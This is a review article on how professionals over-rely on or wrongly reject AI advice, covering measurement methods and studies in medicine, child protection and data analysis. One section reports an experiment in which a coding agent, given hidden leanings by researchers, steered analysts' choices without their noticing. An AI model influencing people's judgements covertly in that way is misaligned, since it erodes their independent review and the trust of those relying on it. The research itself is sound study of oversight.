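# Data provenance for people who review AI outputs, and the balance between over-reliance and skepticism

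## The two errors a reviewer can make

People who check AI outputs can accept one that is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject or ignore one that is right, which is under-reliance. Doctors, analysts, lawyers and caseworkers face both risks because more and more of their work starts from a recommendation or draft that software has produced. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as changing "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". A reviewer here is anyone who must accept, change or reject an AI output before someone acts on it.

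Several kinds of information might help a reviewer, including data provenance (a record of the data an output is based on, where those data came from and how they were processed) and a label showing that a human has already checked the output. Both are meant to reduce bad decisions, but an aid that reduces one of the two errors can easily increase the other.

A patient comes to a clinic with a sore, swollen calf. The clinic's software suggests a muscle strain, and the doctor must decide whether to accept that or send the patient for a scan to look for a blood clot. In this simplified example, the cause must be one or the other. If the software is right and the doctor accepts its suggestion, the patient goes home with sound advice; if the doctor rejects it, the patient has an unnecessary scan. If the software is wrong and the doctor rejects its suggestion, the scan finds the clot; if the doctor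 accepts it, the patient goes home with a clot in the leg.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* on the same four outcomes, also for choices between two options. With only two options, rejecting a wrong suggestion always gives the right answer, but a doctor with twenty possible diagnoses can correctly reject the software's suggestion and still choose another wrong one. Many outputs also combine many small decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, treats each statement in a text as a separate case, in which the person checking it can correct an unsupported statement or spoil a true one. Changing an output then amounts to rejecting parts of it.

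Both errors are older than modern AI. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The older literature calls the first error misuse and the second disuse.

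### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the observable behaviour that may follow. In their account, beliefs about a system influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the system, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A person may also rely on advice from someone they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice available.

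Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately, accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

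Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, from resolution, which is how finely that trust tracks differences in capability. A doctor who correctly believes that the software is right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust, but may still not know which cases it gets wrong.

### Where the errors come from

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's advice more weight than the available evidence warrants. The doctor has felt that the calf is warm and knows that the patient has just come off a long flight, but still accepts the system's suggestion of "muscle strain". Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, which AHRQ notes is especially likely when the system is highly reliable. A complacent doctor never really checks the suggestion against the leg. The two errors are hard to distinguish in practice.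 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, concluded that they overlap, that attention is central to both, and that experts are prone to them as well as novices.

Anchoring is more general. The first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it, whether it came from a machine, another person or themselves. A doctor who reads the software's answer of "strain" before examining the patient may anchor on it, while one who commits to a diagnosis first may anchor on that and reject good advice. Algorithm aversion pushes people only towards rejection, because they discount advice that comes from an algorithm. The term applies only when the advice deserved more weight than it got, so it doesn't cover a doctor who sensibly overrules software with a poor record on clots.

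These are possible causes, and a single bad decision is seldom enough to tell which one applies. The doctor who sends home a patient with a clot may have deferred to the software, or may not know the signs of a clot and would have made the same mistake without the software.

People who rely too heavily on a system can make two kinds of error. They make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they fail to act because the system did not flag anything. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, adds that a clinician who makes a commission error does so despite having information that contradicts the advice. Prescribing software can cause both errors. A false alert about two drugs may lead a doctor to drop a medicine that the patient needs, and a missing alert may lead the doctor to sign a dangerous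 prescription. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the alerts failed to appear than when they had no alert software.

Omission errors do not fit the four outcomes neatly, because a blank screen does not look like an output. The simplest solution is to treat the blank screen as an output meaning "nothing wrong here", which the reviewer then accepts. A study that counts only displayed recommendations will miss these errors.

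### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

The usual measures are simple shares:

- Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

The two error rates have different denominators, so a reviewer can do badly on both at once. The rate of agreement with the AI cannot replace them. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an AI that is correct in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If the person accepts the seven correct ones, every final decision is correct. If the person instead accepts all three wrong ones and overrides three correct ones, only 40% of the decisions are correct, although the rate of agreement is still 70%.

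They also use "over-reliance" in another sense, to mean accepting the AI's recommendations more often than the AI is right over a whole run of decisions. By that definition, someone who accepts 70% of this AI's recommendations at random relies on it by exactly the right amount, yet can expect to be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who accepts everything. The case-by-case sense is more useful for reviewers, who have to decide cases one at a time.

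Schemmer and colleagues think that the case-by-case shares still hide something important. If a doctor accepts a right suggestion, the doctor may have recognised that it was right, or may have held the same view all along. Their remedy is to have people answer twice: the person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

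- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person gave up a wrong first answer for the AI's right one ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept a right first answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1, with 1 as the ideal, and neither can be calculated without the person's first answer. Suppose the doctor had already decided on a strain before seeing the same answer on the screen, and the patient has a clot. The case raises the simple share of wrong outputs accepted, even though the software didn't change the doctor's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when the first decision and the advice match. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical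 difference between cases where an AI leads a competent person to abandon the right answer and cases where the person would have been wrong anyway.

This method requires a procedure that many workplaces do not follow. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people give no independent answer before seeing the AI's, and that asking for one risks anchoring them on their own guess. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps, and 20 used laypeople or crowd workers. So the ratios in this literature probably describe people who have thought harder about the case beforehand, and have less professional knowledge of it, than the usual reviewer in a hospital or law firm.

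### How the stakes change the best balance

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and two reviewers check its outputs. Reviewer A accepts 95% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 85% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that, as in the two-option clinic, rejecting a right output always produces an error and rejecting a wrong one always corrects it. The last column shows the results for a person who accepts everything.

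| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 85.5 | 76.5 | 90 |
| Right outputs rejected | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Final decisions right | 87.5 | 82.5 | 90 |
| Cost of errors, both kinds equal | 12.5 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Cost of errors, wrong acceptance ten times worse | 84.5 | 53.5 | 100 |

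A is more accurate than B, 87.5 to 82.5. But accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, and few people would say a missed clot and a wasted scan are equally bad. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, A's weighted error total is 4.5 + (8 × 10) = 84.5 and B's is 13.5 + (4 × 10) = 53.5. B has the lower total whenever a wrong acceptance is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

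*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a general rule for where a reviewer should draw the line. It comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. With costs alone in play, the rule reduces to:

Threshold = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of rejecting a right output ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

The threshold is a likelihood ratio. To justify rejection, the warning signs in a case must be at least that many times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. For this AI, the threshold is 9 when the two errors are equally harmful, so a reviewer needs strong evidence to overrule it. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to 0.9, and the reviewer should reject even when the signs lean very slightly towards the output being right. Advice to be more sceptical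 can therefore be good in one office and bad in another that uses the same software.

The column for the person who accepts everything shows that, when both errors are weighted equally, this person does better than either reviewer. Most of A's errors come from accepting wrong outputs, so by the usual definition A's main fault is over-reliance, yet A would have scored higher by relying on the AI more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find this contradiction in published experiments and attribute it to the definition, which judges each acceptance by whether the output turned out to be right.

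Guo and colleagues instead start from an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the real one and chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI when the two answers differ. A second ideal decision-maker must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the best cases for it. The difference in payoff between the first ideal and the second is the loss from relying too much or too little. The remaining gap between the second ideal and the real person is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

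### Better discrimination or a general shift in trust

B rejects three times as many outputs as A (19.5 against 6.5), but about 31% of the outputs each reviewer rejects are wrong. Greater suspicion alone would not explain this. A reviewer who only became more suspicious would also reject outputs that looked less doubtful, so the percentage of rejected outputs that were wrong would fall.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from the criterion in AI-assisted decisions. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence a person requires before acting. d′ is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects minus the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects, after each share is converted to a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who cannot tell wrong outputs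 from right ones scores 0. Reviewer A scores 0.80 and Reviewer B scores 1.29.

Suppose A's employer sends a stern memo about AI mistakes. A gets no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones but rejects outputs more readily, until A, like B, rejects 60% of the wrong ones. On the same bell-curve model, A would now also reject about 29% of right outputs, compared with B's 15%. Only about 70 of the 100 final decisions would be right. At ten-to-one stakes, A's errors would total about 66 units, down from 84.5 but still well above B's 53.5. To close the rest of the gap, A would have to discriminate better between right and wrong outputs.

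An aid can seem to improve reviewers' judgment when it only makes them accept AI outputs more or less readily overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there is no evidence from this experiment that people became better at telling the two apart. If the AI is right more often than it is wrong, accepting its advice more readily is enough to raise the share of appropriate decisions.

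Schemmer and colleagues interpret their own experiment more hopefully. They asked 200 people recruited online to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and showed half of them which words had driven the AI's verdict. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlighted words and 29.6% without, while relative self-reliance was 69.5% and 71.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. They conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more often. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because the gain in AI reliance only just reached significance (p = 0.05) and a study of this size could easily miss a modest drop in self-reliance. Trust ratings hardly differed, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour. Source citations may work differently from explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language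 Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas clickable sources lowered it on wrong answers.

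## Evidence that professionals accept wrong AI advice

The idea of automation bias comes from research on airline pilots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues staged automation failures in simulators for pilots of highly automated aircraft. Some pilots missed problems that the system did not flag, and some acted on false alerts that other instruments contradicted. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared.

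Most of the later evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier medical studies in which clinicians gave up a right answer for a computer's wrong one at rates of 6% to 11%. It also cites a pooled estimate that faulty decision support makes a wrong judgement 26% more likely. Results from newer experiments range from a collapse in accuracy to almost no effect, and much of that variation arises because the experimenters compared different things.

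### Right suggestions against wrong ones

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a grade for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

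Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar study with text instead of images. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read 15 invented case reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with expert opinion and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

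| Who decided | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

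The figures for residents are for the next step they recommended, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

Experience helped in both experiments, but by very different amounts. The most experienced radiologists still lost almost 37 percentage points, while the advanced residents, who were still in training, lost about one. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find the evidence before weighing it against the suggestion, whereas the residents had the findings written out, so a badly wrong risk estimate clashed with the text. The advanced residents noticed, and their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 in the early-stage group.

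Neither comparison includes people working without AI, so the falls in the table overstate the harm. Suppose a radiologist would get 60% right alone, 80% with right suggestions and 45% with wrong ones. The wrong suggestions lowered that radiologist's accuracy by 15 points, not 35, because the other 20 points are the benefit that right suggestions would have added. Even with a correct risk estimate, the early-stage residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS category. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues count every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, but some of those answers were probably mistakes that a beginner would have made anyway.

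There is also evidence that doctors can resist bad AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave them wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more.

But some tools can make skilled people less accurate. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software than without it. A likely reason is that the software left some of those cancers unmarked and these readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Weaker readers would have missed those cancers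 anyway.

Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to stop them from accepting its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

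Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with planted errors; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

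These averages cover all six cases, and both groups saw the same recommendations in three of them. If the physicians who got planted errors did as well on those three cases as the other group did overall, they still ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors. So they probably recognized much of the bad advice as wrong or never consulted it. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also provides little evidence about time pressure, because everyone had the same 75 minutes.

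### Right answers that the AI overturned

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The first round recorded each person's unaided answers. The estimates came from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

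An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative, which can lead to the wrong treatment.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, pathologists who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold when working alone followed a wrong AI figure to the other side. Rosbach and colleagues report this as a 7% rate of automation bias. In another 29 estimates, pathologists followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one.

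The 7% probably understates how often people give in to wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist was wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues divide only by the cases where the person was right at first and the AI's advice was wrong, which would give a higher figure here. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment did the second round without AI. Pathologists often disagree on this kind of estimate, and one who sees the same image again after two weeks may well give a different number, so some of the 38 estimates would have changed from right to wrong even without the AI's advice.

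The AI improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the mean absolute error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But at the 25% threshold, where the estimate affects what happens to the patient, there were 38 harmful changes with the AI and 29 helpful ones. The difference is small and could be due to chance. Still, average accuracy is a poor guide to an aid's effect on decisions that depend on a single cut-off.

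This experiment also provides the most evidence about time pressure. For half the images in each round, the pathologists had a ten-second countdown. They gave in to wrong advice in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without it. When they gave in under the countdown, they ended up further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI's figure more weight in general under the countdown, with the average rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the figure and 1 means adopting it. Nineteen cases per condition is too few to be sure about the size of the errors, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that real time pressure comes more from having many cases to review than from a clock.

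More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The weight they gave it was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step experience scale, so someone with more than 15 years in the field would give it about 0.18 less weight than someone with under five. However, only two of the 28 participants had under five years of experience. People who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while people who felt sure when working with the AI relied on it more.

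### Labels that the patients' outcomes contradicted

Unlike the doctors in the experiments above, those in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) learned the outcome of every decision. In two experiments, a total of 223 physicians recruited online each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

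In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Each physician therefore treated about ten fewer patients in the second group, which at those recovery rates meant about five fewer recoveries. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50, the physicians rated the drug 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

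In the experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect: 70% of patients recovered whether they got it or not. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was 0.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. But 60 patients are fairly weak evidence against the labels. In the experiment with the working drug, an average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples that small, chance alone could make the recovery rates differ by up to 28 percentage points (95% range). A physician who believed the classifier had been properly tested therefore had some reason to keep believing its labels. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably did assume proper testing, because the instructions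 did not say whether anyone had validated the system.

The high ratings for the useless drug are harder to excuse, but the AI may not be the cause. When most patients recover anyway, people tend to credit the treatment, whether or not they use AI. Vinas and colleagues had no group of physicians who worked without labels, so only the 20-point difference between the two kinds of patient can be attributed to the AI.

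Medical training did not visibly protect the physicians, since an earlier study by the same group found the same pattern among ordinary internet users. However, the physicians had little chance to apply their training, because they saw only a label and an outcome, with no medical history or symptoms. Vinas and colleagues did not vary time pressure. They asked the 105 physicians how reliable they thought the AI was, and the answers did not predict how closely the physicians followed the labels, which is another case of trust not matching reliance.

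### Is the machine to blame, or the wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the Pakistani result automation bias, arguing that it shows the effect of inaccurate information, whatever its source. Both groups of physicians had an AI adviser, but they differed in whether its advice was correct. Similarly, nobody would call it textbook bias if doctors did worse with a textbook that had three wrong pages than with a correct copy.

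The objection applies equally to the studies by Dratsch and colleagues and by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, which also varied whether the advice was correct but kept its source the same. It applies only partly to the pathology experiment, because people there abandoned answers they had reached alone. But a respected colleague might have persuaded them to do the same.

A hospital deciding whether to install an AI tool needs to know how many of the tool's errors will reach patients. Whether doctors would have deferred to a human in the same way makes no difference to that decision, but it matters a lot when choosing a remedy. Warning doctors about AI might help if they trust advice more because it comes from a machine. If they accept any plausible wrong answer, such a warning wouldn't address the cause, and they need a better way of checking advice in general.

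To separate the two explanations, researchers could give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in the same words, telling half that it came from an AI and half that it came from a colleague. If more doctors accept it when told it came from an AI, the difference is due to the stated source. Equal acceptance would support the explanation given by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. A third group with no advice would show how many doctors get the case wrong on their own.

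The two advisers would also need to seem equally accurate, or the doctors could reasonably prefer the one with the better record. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used this kind of control in a survey of 372 Danish primary care physicians, but compared AI with established diagnostic tools, not with a colleague.

The indirect evidence is mixed. People usually move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. The pathologists in their own study moved about half of the way towards the AI's advice, and general practitioners in an earlier study of cancer risk did much the same. These professionals seem to have given AI advice more weight than people usually give human advice, but this is weak evidence because the tasks and the quality of the advice also differed.

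Experts also accept misleading information when no machine is involved. In an experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as undergraduates' did. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and said they had based their valuations on the property and their professional judgement.

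### When neither answer is wrong

The term over-reliance does not clearly apply when two answers are both reasonable, as is often the case in professional work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, released by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such a case with 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each analyst evaluated an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended either extending it to all farms or ending it.

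The analysis required four choices before the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare farms by adjusting for their differences in level, or by comparing how they changed over time
- assess the effect for all members or only for farms enrolled in the programme
- weight farms by how much they produce or count each farm equally

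For every decision, including the final recommendation, a competent analyst could defend either option. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on a German technology site, the agent was instructed to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

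The analysts took the agent's side on the four analytical choices 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This means an agent that leaned towards an option made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than an agent that leaned the other way. The effect on the final recommendation was 17 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices largely determine what the data seem to show. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's assigned leanings alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

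The usual shares and ratios cannot show whether this is over-reliance, because there are no wrong outputs to count. Under Guo and colleagues' approach, there is no loss if both options are equally good.

That verdict has some merit, because an analyst with no strong view who accepts a reasonable suggestion has not made a mistake. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so the 86% includes many cases in which the analyst had no independent opinion to give up. It is more troubling that 60% of analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed.

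Any harm lies outside the single decision. A client who pays for an expert's recommendation expects the expert's own judgement to have shaped it. A second reviewer who looks only for errors will find nothing to correct. With no assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, according to KIberblick, so ten teams using it could reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm one another. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家.

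The analysts' explanations afterwards gave little sign of the agent's influence. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, although 77% repeated at least one of its arguments when they justified their choices, some almost word for word. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

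The 15% supports only limited conclusions. An analyst who has to justify a choice will normally give the reasons for it, and a good reason is still good if someone else thought of it first. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. In either case, a written justification is poor evidence that a person reached a conclusion independently, which matters to any organisation that relies on a signature as proof of review.

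Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, IT之家 reports, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The agent had instructions to take a side, which probably made it more insistent than usual. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations are unlikely to explain away the 72-point effect, but it could well be smaller in ordinary use.

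The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the coin flips decided only which side the agent took. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, and the people who worked without one may have differed in skill or effort. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the agent probably did help, and an analyst who refused its help because of the 86% could easily produce a worse analysis.

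### Evidence from practice

Experiments expose people to far more wrong advice than most working tools would. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 12 of 40 images, and Qazi and colleagues in half the cases. In real workplaces, wrong outputs are rarer and often nobody finds out which ones they were, so field studies tend to measure the overall result without showing how many wrong outputs people accepted.

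The largest such study in medicine is reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. If radiologists had often been less careful when the AI flagged nothing, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screenings. That rate was statistically no worse with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. Some radiologists may still have accepted wrong outputs, but the benefits outweighed any harm this caused.

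Other field evidence is more worrying, though it bears on over-reliance only indirectly. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Doctors who get worse at finding adenomas themselves are less able to notice the ones the software misses. The study only compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may explain the drop.

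Sánchez also describes a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score does not show whether clinicians acted on the model's bad predictions, but routine use had not exposed the weakness. Sánchez concludes overall that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

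Outside medicine, a software fault created something close to a natural experiment at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate, and a computer gives each report a risk score. For a time, the system displayed some scores that it had miscalculated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the physicians who treated fictitious patients for Vinas and colleagues had only a label and the recoveries they could count.

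## Evidence that professionals reject or ignore right AI advice

Child protection staff in Allegheny County were right to override scores that the software had miscalculated. These overrides look the same in a log as mistaken overrides of correct scores, so a high override rate proves under-reliance only if the overridden advice was right.

Doctors often dismiss the safety alerts in hospital prescribing software, but the override rate, the share of alerts they dismiss, doesn't measure how often they reject correct ones. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts, of which 10 point to a real danger, and dismisses 90. If the doctor acts on the 10 real ones, every decision is correct and under-reliance, the share of real dangers dismissed, is zero. If the doctor instead picks 10 alerts at random, on average only one will be real and the doctor will have dismissed the other nine real dangers, so under-reliance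 is 90% with the same override rate.

Judges' overrides are even harder to assess. In some courts, a judge deciding on bail sees a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released. The court finds out what happens when a judge releases a defendant with a high score, but if the judge detains a defendant with a low score, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main difficulties for research that uses records of past decisions. A judge may also have good reasons that the score leaves out. Court records can therefore show how often judges disagree with a score, but not how often they are wrong to do so. Clearer evidence comes from experiments in which researchers establish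 the right answer separately.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several abnormalities and said whether each needed follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probability estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the pooled opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

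The study is now partly out of date. It ran from January to May 2022, according to its public registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), and the AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model that uses only the image. Even so, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal decision-maker who combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

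The radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI than without it. They did respond to it, and their estimates ended up about 18% closer to the AI's than they were without it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their model uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. On that scale, independent pieces of evidence add up:

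Log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without AI)

Someone who correctly combined two independent sources would give a weight of 1 to both the AI (b) and their own reading (d). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 63%, but with the weights from the experiment it rises only to about 40%.

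Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. It can't be the whole explanation, because a person who only moves too little towards good advice should still become more accurate. But the AI made radiologists less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong, and when its own probability was in the uncertain middle range.

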